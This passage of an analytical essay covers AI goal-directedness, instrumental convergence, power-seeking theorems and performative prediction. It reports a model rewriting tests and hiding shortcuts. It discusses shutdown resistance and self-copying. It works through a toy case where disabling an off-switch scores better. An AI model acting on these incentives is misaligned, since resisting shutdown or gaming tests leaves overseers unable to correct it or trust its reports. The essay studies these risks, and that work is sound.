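Drexler accepts it only for foundational drives. In a note to the essay, he lists other routes to goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning, training on human text, and designs that keep a goal active over time. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions and design choices and does not follow from capability alone.

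Boudry and Friederich's answer on deception depends on the same premise. The objection is that an intelligent system that was already selfish might work out how people were selecting systems and hide its selfishness from them. They reply that this is close to circular, since the system must be selfish before it has anything to hide. That is a good answer if natural selection is the only possible origin of selfishness, but the objection is not circular if training on human text or rewards for results could produce the first trace of it. They say that their paper concerns only Darwinian routes to selfishness and does not rule out other catastrophes involving deception.

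The two camps come closest to agreeing on imitation as a source of goal-seeking behaviour. Drexler and LawZero both expect a model to pick up goal-seeking patterns from the people who wrote its training text, and to reproduce them when the context calls for them. Boudry uses the same idea to explain away alarming behaviour, arguing that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare undying love in a romance.

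Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that imitation makes a system resemble the people it imitates. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She can do this without getting drunk. By the same reasoning, a model can predict frightened or kind people without being frightened or kind itself.

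The explanation that a system is imitating human motives is still a hypothesis for any given behaviour, but it can be tested. If a system resists shutdown because characters in stories do, it should resist more when prompts read like those stories, and less if it is trained on text without them. It might also resist when staying on wouldn't help with its task. A system that resists only to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done.

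Training that rewards results can also give a system drives that nobody built in. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model occasionally wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its code. Some users reported that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training that rewards cheating whenever the model can get away with it.

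Drexler's response to such cases is that people still specify the reward from outside, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that reward makes a system want more reward. But the programming model could cheat without wanting more tasks, as long as it favoured passing the tests over solving the problem while it was working.

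### Wanting as steering

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. Their definition doesn't require a feeling, such as thirst or longing, as wanting does in ordinary speech. They take no position on whether such an AI also has human-style desires.

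*The Road to Wanting* describes this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. A rock that rolls downhill and stops in a ravine does not want to reach the bottom. If it kept changing course to avoid ravines, people would begin to say that it wanted to. A thermostat comes a little closer to wanting, but it cannot detect when its method has stopped working, as when someone holds a candle under its sensor.

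The next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp leaves a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. That wasp looks more purposeful because she changed her method and still got the cricket into the burrow.

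Yudkowsky and Soares think that natural selection repeatedly produced this kind of flexibility because it works, and that AI training will too. When a road closes, a driver who knows the map can plan another route, unlike one who has memorised a list of turns. If training rewards success on increasingly hard tasks, it should favour systems that model the world and search for ways to reach an outcome. The forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further, treating want-like behaviour and success at long, difficult projects as more or less the same fact.

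A reply to the same post objects that a system may be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X, and might answer the same question about Y just as well. A route planner can find the fastest way to the airport or the beach without preferring either, so skill at planning need not come with a particular goal. But once a scaffold sets a destination and carries out the planner's answers, the two together steer towards it, like Tallinn's predictor and its "master" program, so the behavioural definition applies to the pair.

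Boudry objects that "goals" means different things for evolved creatures and digital systems. An evolved creature has drives that it can't bargain away, that persist in every situation and that are tied to a sense of self. Boudry writes that the "goals" of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self to preserve. A chess program pursues checkmate only while a game is running. Drexler draws a similar distinction and concludes that people can change learned patterns through training, design and regulation much more easily than they could change foundational drives.

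This is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares because it is consistent with their definition and concerns how lasting the steering is. An animal gets hungry every day, wherever it is. But if a model threatens people only in prompts that resemble a thriller, its developers may be able to remove the habit with a few thousand new training examples. Boudry thinks this is already happening, since AI companies retrain their models in response to deceptive behaviour and newer models score better on alignment tests.

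But dependence on context also makes a habit harder to find. If a habit appears only in unusual circumstances, it may never appear in testing, and developers can't train it away if they haven't noticed it. Müller and colleagues raised this problem about judging systems from the outside. A habit is also hard to remove if the training that makes a model useful strengthens it, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect is true of the cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Drexler gives good reasons to expect that learned patterns can change, but how easily they change has to be tested, and may differ from one pattern to another.

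### Does a machine only follow instructions?

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues more directly for "yes" in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Fortnow thinks of all computing as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed list of rules. He argues that such a machine has no wants because it only follows its rules.

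Fortnow knows that simple rules can have consequences nobody can foresee. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, shows that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But being unable to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. Fortnow writes that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training, not a sign of independent agency. Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

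The warning about complexity is sound. We can't predict tomorrow's weather by reading the equations of physics, but that doesn't mean the weather has plans. The argument that a system has no goals because it follows rules is weaker. One of Fortnow's readers replied that following instructions at a low level might amount to agency at a higher one. Another asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can produce beings that at least appear to have goals.

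A system can be accurately described both as a mechanism and as pursuing a goal. A chess engine only does arithmetic, but assuming that it is trying to win still predicts its moves, as in Dennett's test. Similarly, tracing goal-directed behaviour to training explains where it came from but doesn't make it any less goal-directed, just as a person whose ambition comes from their upbringing is still ambitious.

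Experts have also misjudged what machines can do by reasoning only from how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes an interview in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that a machine would always remain a machine, a tool to help players prepare, and would never beat him. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. It was still a machine that followed instructions, but Kasparov could not have predicted how well it would play from that fact alone.

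*Machine wanting* (2013) gives a different reason for doubting that computers want anything. It argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that does only logic will never want or care. That may be true of logic on paper, but a running computer is also a physical object, and when a program controls a motor, its calculations have physical effects. The paper also argues that all goal-directed systems share a certain physical structure, so a critic would have to show that AI systems lack that structure, not just that they compute.

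### Living things and goals of their own

Some scientists think the missing structure is life, or something close to it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) explains this view by drawing on Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who works in a tradition that the biologist Francisco Varela helped found. A living cell constantly produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It needs food and energy from outside to do this, but it must also stay separate from its surroundings, and it dies if it lets in too much or too little. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone thinks of them.

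A language model has nothing comparable at stake. Its parameters don't decay if it gives a bad answer, and its words don't help maintain it. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems in general do not maintain themselves and that their operation is not organised around preserving their own existence. Di Paolo does not rule out an artificial system that cares about itself. It might be a robot whose skills fade without practice but which overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot might respond to a request by suggesting that the job wait until tomorrow.

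On this view, a machine with goals of its own would be less obliging than today's chatbots, because it would put its own existence ahead of the user's request. Di Paolo used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. A chatbot's readiness to work at any hour is a sign that it has no stake in its own existence.

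The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people give it. Di Paolo's account reverses that order, because a being that cares about existing cares about it first and about its tasks second. But Hinton's claim can be true even if the agent cares about nothing. To copy itself to a second machine, the translation system would only have needed to treat staying on as a step towards finishing the job, and the company would have had an unauthorised copy whether or not the system cared about existing.

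So the argument from living systems is much more relevant to whether a machine's goals are its own than to what the machine will do. A virus has no wish to harm anyone, but it still makes people ill. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the survival instinct people see in AI systems is an illusion, which they fall for because the systems use language so well. But she told Quanta that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

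## When does an objective reward acting on the world?

An engineer can work out what a system's training objective rewards without settling whether the system can want or care about anything. The objective rewards acting on the world if the system could raise its score by changing some part of it. Unlike a calculator, a system that earns points for getting things done can nearly always do this, and its score often depends on parts of the world that its developers never thought about.

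Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, approach the problem with a causal influence diagram. It has nodes for the system's decision, its score, and anything else that matters, such as the contents of a file or a user's opinion. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means that the system has that information when it decides.

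### Following the arrows

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something because the influence pays off in the score. Everitt and colleagues define it with a thought experiment. Suppose the system could choose how its decision affects one variable X, say a user's opinion, while all the other effects of the decision stayed the same. The objective gives an incentive to control X if, for every policy that scores as well as possible,

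expected score with X as a different decision would have made it ≠ expected score as things are.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → score.

For such a path to exist, the system must be able to affect X, and X must affect the score. Without one, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because some numbers create it and others don't.

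A calculator has no score at all, so its diagram has nowhere for a path to end. Someone could add a score, for example a factory test that compares the display with the right answer:

display → test result ← right answer.

There is still no arrow from the display to the right answer, because what a calculator displays cannot change arithmetic. The calculator could improve its score only by influencing its own display.

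A predictor trained on a fixed dataset has a diagram of the same shape. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. If the university trains it on the records of past students, the diagram is

prediction → error ← recorded grade.

The predictor would score better if it could set the students' grades, but the grades are already recorded. Pretraining a language model works the same way, since the next word of an old newspaper article stays the same whatever the model predicts. The diagram changes once people act on the predictions and developers train the model on the outcomes.

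A predictor with no incentive to control anything can still do harm, for example by discriminating. In the university example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. The most accurate predictor therefore uses the school, so its predictions vary with race. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and they remove it by taking the school out of the predictor's inputs.

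Now take a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. Its diagram contains at least three paths:

- commands → program works → tests pass → reward
- commands → contents of the tests → tests pass → reward
- commands → machine stays on → tests pass → reward

The developers had only the working program in mind, but the objective can also give the system an incentive to rewrite the tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did, or to keep the machine running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that an advanced system would manipulate its objective or its human overseer to get reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this worry in the same way, since both the objective and the overseer lie on a path from the system's decisions to its score. If a recommender earns points for clicks, its users' opinions lie on such a path too.

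These incentives don't cover side effects. If a delivery robot's fastest route crosses a flower bed, every top-scoring policy may crush the flowers, though the robot gains nothing from crushing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention and control incentives have the same graphical criteria, so an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a path from its decision through that outcome to its score. No such path runs through the crushed flowers, so the robot ruins them without intending to, and the diagram doesn't show that it will.

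The method also depends on somebody drawing the right arrows, and it can't compare the strength of two incentives, because that requires numbers.

### A switch-off in ten steps

Suppose a system runs for up to 10 steps and earns 1 point for each step in which it works. There is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off after step 2. The system can spend step 1 disabling the switch, which earns no points but always succeeds.

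If it simply works, it gets 2 points for certain and another 8 half of the time:

2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.

If it disables the switch, it earns no point for step 1 but one for each of the other nine steps, for a total of 9.

This objective includes no bonus for staying on, which is valuable only because it leads to more points for work. The risk of being switched off also doesn't have to be high for this result to hold. If p is the probability of a switch-off, leaving the switch alone earns 10 − 8p points on average, so disabling it is better whenever p is above 1 in 8. A penalty of more than 3 points for disabling the switch would remove the incentive, provided that the developers noticed every time.

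Developers can also remove the incentive by shortening the period they score. If they score a decision only on the current step, working gets 1 and disabling the switch gets 0. Someone may still switch the system off later, but later steps don't count, so the objective gives no incentive to prevent it. In the diagram, no arrow leads from "still on" to the score. The table shows what happens if scoring stops after a given number of steps.

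| Steps that count | Average score for working throughout | Score for disabling the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |

Disabling the switch becomes the better choice once five steps count. Reinforcement learning often uses a more gradual cut-off called discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If all ten steps count, disabling the switch is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.75.

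A short scoring horizon solves less than the table may suggest, because a "step" is whatever the developers score as one unit. If they score an afternoon of programming by running tests at the end, a shutdown mid-afternoon falls within the step. If they reward a chatbot when a customer renews a subscription a month later, its horizon is a month, even if it replies in a second. A short horizon also doesn't remove the incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattering the person who awards the current point.

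### Instrumental convergence and its condition

Disabling the switch would earn 9 points instead of 6 whatever the work was, whether translating software or counting paperclips. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) traces the idea to Omohundro's 2008 paper, whose reasoning came from microeconomics. Omohundro argued that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody had programmed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the thesis its standard form, which is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.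 Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

The argument for instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on a goal, and Drexler accepted it only under this condition. Chin gives the example of a chess computer whose only purpose is to win, which has a reason to avoid being switched off during a game. A program that rates chess moves for a person to read, and pursues no goal, has no such reason. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow wonders why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and manage someone's money without wanting to do any of it. Gallow calls this a fair concern but grants, for the sake of argument, that the system has desires. Someone who thinks AI systems are like calculators rejects that assumption, and instrumental convergence gives them no reason to change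 their mind, because it describes what follows from having a goal and doesn't show that a system has one.

### The theorem about power

Omohundro and Bostrom made this argument in words, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave one of the first mathematical versions in 2015. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem that several others build on. They used a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which has a finite number of states, actions that move the system between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

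In their small example, the system starts in a square with three exits. One leads to "off", which the system can never leave, another to a room on the left with one square where it can stay, and the last to a room on the right with two such squares. If only the average reward over a very long time matters, the best plan is to go to the resting place with the highest reward and stay there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four resting places in 24 different orders, with no reward anywhere else. In 6 of these, "off" has the 4. In the other 18, an optimal system avoids being switched off, because the highest reward is at one of the other three resting places.

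The general proof takes any reward function that makes "off" the best place to end up and swaps the reward for "off" with the reward for a resting place in one of the rooms. After the swap, the best plan is to stay on. Every reward function that favors "off" therefore has a counterpart that favors staying on, so those favoring "off" can never be the majority. "Most" in the theorem means most of the ways of rearranging a reward function among the states. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share in this example from a half to three-quarters. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it best to die immediately.

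Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best achievable total reward − reward for the state itself).

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the system can no longer affect it, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the system can only get that one state's reward. A resting place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that when one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. Under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open are also optimal more often.

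The conditions are strict, since the environment must have a finite number of states and the right symmetries, and the system must act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that systems usually can't observe everything relevant to a real task, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal systems would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

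The scoring horizon also matters. When γ is 0, an optimal policy moves to the next state with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues note that, if every state's reward comes from the same random distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be best. The extra resting place on the right no longer matters because the system would reach it too late for its reward to count.

None of this applies to a system that optimises no outcome. The university's predictor gets the same next student's record whatever grade it predicts for a past student, so no prediction keeps more options open than another. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that values all states equally, for which every policy is optimal, including going straight to "off".

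### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than either, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

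Gallow finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "will be incentivised". It may mean that having something would be useful, or that pursuing it would be worth the time and risk. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. The ten-step example passes the stricter test, because the 9 points already account for the step that the system uses on the switch. This calculation is missing from many informal arguments that AI systems will seek power.

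Thorstad also challenges the way Turner and colleagues' theorem counts states, using a case called Dreamland. In this case, "off" is replaced with a large sealed network of harmless states in which the system only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. If real systems would behave that way, engineers could easily keep them harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible system would treat all the sheep-counting states as much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

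The dilemma is a serious problem for predictions based on counting states. It doesn't affect the ten-step example, because counting sheep earns no points there, however many ways there are to do it.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal rearrangements. But this doesn't make him lucky not to be a criminal, since his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign values at random either. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that people want to know what will happen given the choices human designers are likely to make, while the theorems assume almost nothing about designers.

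To support the view that training can instil decent values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence against the old fear that a machine would take an instruction to cure cancer literally. But a model that gives the right answer in a chat may not act on it when it has tools and a task to finish.

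### What follows from random goals?

For the sake of argument, Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and still doesn't find most of the convergence that Bostrom expected. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would protect her own life. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the milk.

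Gallow does find that Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. These tendencies can be weak. In one illustration with three options, Sia picks the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. The tendencies can also conflict, because an action that opens up more choices usually makes the future less predictable, and Gallow has no idea which tendency would be stronger in a given decision. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the preference for keeping current desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

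Gallow's even odds are compatible with Turner and colleagues' result because the two concern different kinds of choice. Suppose an agent gives three outcomes random values between 0 and 1, and switching off leads to one of them. If staying on leads to one of the other two by the toss of a coin, the agent prefers to stay on half of the time. If it can instead choose between those two, it prefers to stay on two-thirds of the time, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best. The advantage comes from being able to choose later, which is also why Gallow finds a tendency to favour more choices.

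*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the most careful defence of the thesis. It does not rely on the special environments and reward functions of the earlier theorems. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and that its utilities are random. Tarsney excludes agents that value every outcome equally, since such a system in effect has no goals and hardly counts as an agent. This defence therefore leaves out the same systems as the power theorem.

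Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. With a little idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that one by staying alive and doing nothing.

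Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can then predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A different position lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Now consider two agents, which give every outcome a utility of either 0 or 1:

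| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: likes only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the outcome it dislikes than favour the one it likes, and the reverse is true of an agent that is hard to please. So we need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

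The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find this attractive, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more predictive for an AI system with a real chance of dominating everyone else than for one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open whether developers can reliably give them good ones. Having power in this sense also doesn't always mean that others lose out. If everyone ordering a pizza would happily accept anyone's choice of toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

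Tarsney answers the charge that instrumental convergence is empty, but not Thorstad's point that training isn't random. The better reply to Thorstad is to look at particular objectives. Thorstad doesn't rob banks, because he has other values that weigh against the money. The ten-step objective includes nothing that weighs against the points, so the best policy under it is to disable the switch. We can see this without counting reward functions. Developers can add penalties and other values, but each must be large enough and apply in the right cases. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

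Thorstad's objections are strongest against the prediction that AI systems will disempower humanity, and much weaker against the smaller claim that an objective can reward a system for staying switched on or gaining access to more resources. Thorstad even says it is unsurprising that artificial agents would seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, which just means being better placed to achieve whatever goals they have.

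### Incentives that a system never learns

These calculations all describe the best policy for an objective, but training may produce a different policy. Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes the function that developers reward during training from any function that the system learns to optimise internally, and notes that some researchers doubt systems will learn such a function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner, the lead author of the power theorem, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

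Suppose developers train the ten-step system in a laboratory where nobody ever uses the switch. Working throughout then earns 10 points and disabling the switch earns 9, so training discourages the system from disabling it. If the system later works in an office where people use the switch half the time, disabling the switch would earn 9 points, while leaving it alone would earn 6 on average. But if the system only learned to keep working, it will do so until someone switches it off. The same could happen if people in the laboratory did use the switch but the system never tried disabling it, like the robot vacuum whose bin stayed locked during training.

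Another system trained in the same laboratory might have learned to get as much work done as possible. It too would have scored 10 points every time, because leaving the switch alone was the best way to get work done there. In the office, it would have a reason to disable the switch if it understood what the switch was for. *The Veto Variable* describes a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument assumes that the agent has learned a goal, but the laboratory scores can't show whether it has, because both systems have the same perfect record.

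## When does a system that only gives answers stop resembling a calculator?

An answer-only system outputs only information, such as a prediction or a plan. It cannot disable a switch or copy itself to a second machine, and it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Like a calculator, forecasting programs, recommenders, chatbots and planners mostly do nothing until someone asks. The comparison also assumes that the system computes a fixed function, has no stake in how people use its output, and does not affect its own inputs. These three assumptions can fail, though a system can violate one of them without having any incentive to influence anybody.

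### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, a forecast that a bank is about to collapse can cause the collapse, because depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw theirs first. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. A system that makes such predictions violates the assumption about inputs, because its forecasts help produce the outcomes that people later use to score and retrain it.

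Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them their best average score when they report the probability they really believe. Under squared error, a common example, if there is a 30% chance of rain, a forecast of 0.30 has an average error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.20 has one of 0.22. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reports that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and traces an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops the assumption and shows that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

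Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a shaky local bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the run happens with probability 0.30. If it is 50% or higher, they panic and the run happens with probability 0.95. Two forecasts are then self-consistent, meaning that they match the probability of a run once readers have seen them. They are 0.30 and 0.95, and both are honest. The average squared error of a self-consistent forecast p is p × (1 − p), so

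- a forecast of 0.30 has an error of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21;
- a forecast of 0.95 has an error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The forecast that causes the run has less than a quarter of the error, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one. A system could score well this way without lying or having any ill will toward the bank.

Whether a real system would learn to cause bank runs depends on how its developers train and select it. If they train it on a fixed dataset of past forecasts and past runs, it isn't rewarded for causing panic, because its forecasts can't change whether those banks failed. The same is true of pretraining a language model, which uses another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token.

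The newspaper might retrain its system every month on the latest outcomes. If the system starts with a forecast of 0.60, depositors panic, 95% of the banks in the new data suffer runs, and the next version forecasts 0.95, as do all later versions. If it starts at 0.40, the next version and all later ones forecast 0.30. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses several procedures of this kind, which hold the outcomes fixed while they adjust the forecast. Under suitable conditions these procedures settle on self-consistent forecasts, but accidents such as the starting point determine which one they reach. The newspaper could therefore end up causing runs even though its training never favoured the forecast that causes them.

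Selecting models by their results can reward a model for causing what it forecasts, even if no step in its training did. If a newspaper group gives each of its local papers a different model and, after a year, keeps the one with the lowest error, its managers will probably choose a model that forecasts 0.95 and causes panics.

A system that maximises its score may also stop being honest. In the simple example, the best forecast happens to be true because depositors react only to whether the number is above or below 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues use a bank whose depositors respond to every percentage point, and its self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these, 10% and 90% have the lowest average squared error, at 0.09. A forecast of 100% would overstate the danger, since it would raise the real chance of a run to only about 94.6%, but its average squared error would be 0.054,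 which is better than that of any honest forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, including some in which only one self-consistent forecast exists. They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with random rules for how the forecast affected the world. The forecasts with the best scores were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

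Better scoring rules help only a little. For a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can achieve the same for three or more outcomes. Even for a yes-or-no question, the rule would favour either the highest or the lowest of the self-consistent forecasts, so it could still favour the panic. This is one reason some researchers would rather change how developers train forecasters than how they score them.

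These results all come from mathematics and simulation. They show that an objective can reward a forecaster for causing events, but they aren't evidence that any forecasting system has learned to do so.

### Recommendations that change tastes

A recommender, which chooses the videos, articles or posts to show someone next, usually differs from a calculator in two ways. Its recommendations affect what people click on, and those clicks become its later inputs. Its developers also keep updating it with the new data, so the same input can produce a quite different recommendation a month later.

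Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users' tastes depends on which clicks it is rewarded for. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 40% of videos about celebrity feuds, but after seeing ten feud videos develops a taste for them and clicks on 80%. A recommender rewarded only for the next click will show gardening. Over 100 videos, however, gardening would get about 50 clicks, while feuds would get about 76 (4 from the first ten videos and 72 from the other 90). A recommender rewarded for clicks on all 100 videos therefore has an incentive to change the user's taste. In this example, showing feuds earns more clicks than showing gardening once the reward covers at least 14 videos.

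Much of the early research on this incentive used simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) called an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the objective but the learning system doesn't act on it. To find out when a change in the training method would reveal such an incentive, they built tests simple enough for a learning program to exploit any incentive it detected.

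In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other became exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. With ordinary training, the program did not use this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often gave worse predictions that made later rounds easier. The scoring formula was the same as before, but copies that happened to use the trick had better scores when the worst were replaced.

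The other test was a game in which the program lost half a point by cooperating but gained a full point in the next round. Its training counted only the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Selection among copies often produced cooperation anyway, and Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, produced it in three of five runs without such selection. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and the learning method can reinforce it even though it didn't cause them. Counting only the current reward therefore removes the incentive to seek later ones less reliably than the game's payoffs alone suggest.

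Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender was scored on how well it predicted clicks. Showing an article increased a simulated user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests change faster and further. Rotating the programs through separate copies of their environment worked as a remedy in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

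The change in users was built into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how easily real readers change. It is more useful for understanding selection. A company that tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing something similar to population-based training, even if each version learned only from the next click.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Some tastes also made users more predictable, and so easier to engage. The long-term recommender pushed nearly everyone towards the same narrow range of tastes. The short-sighted one did this too, but much less.

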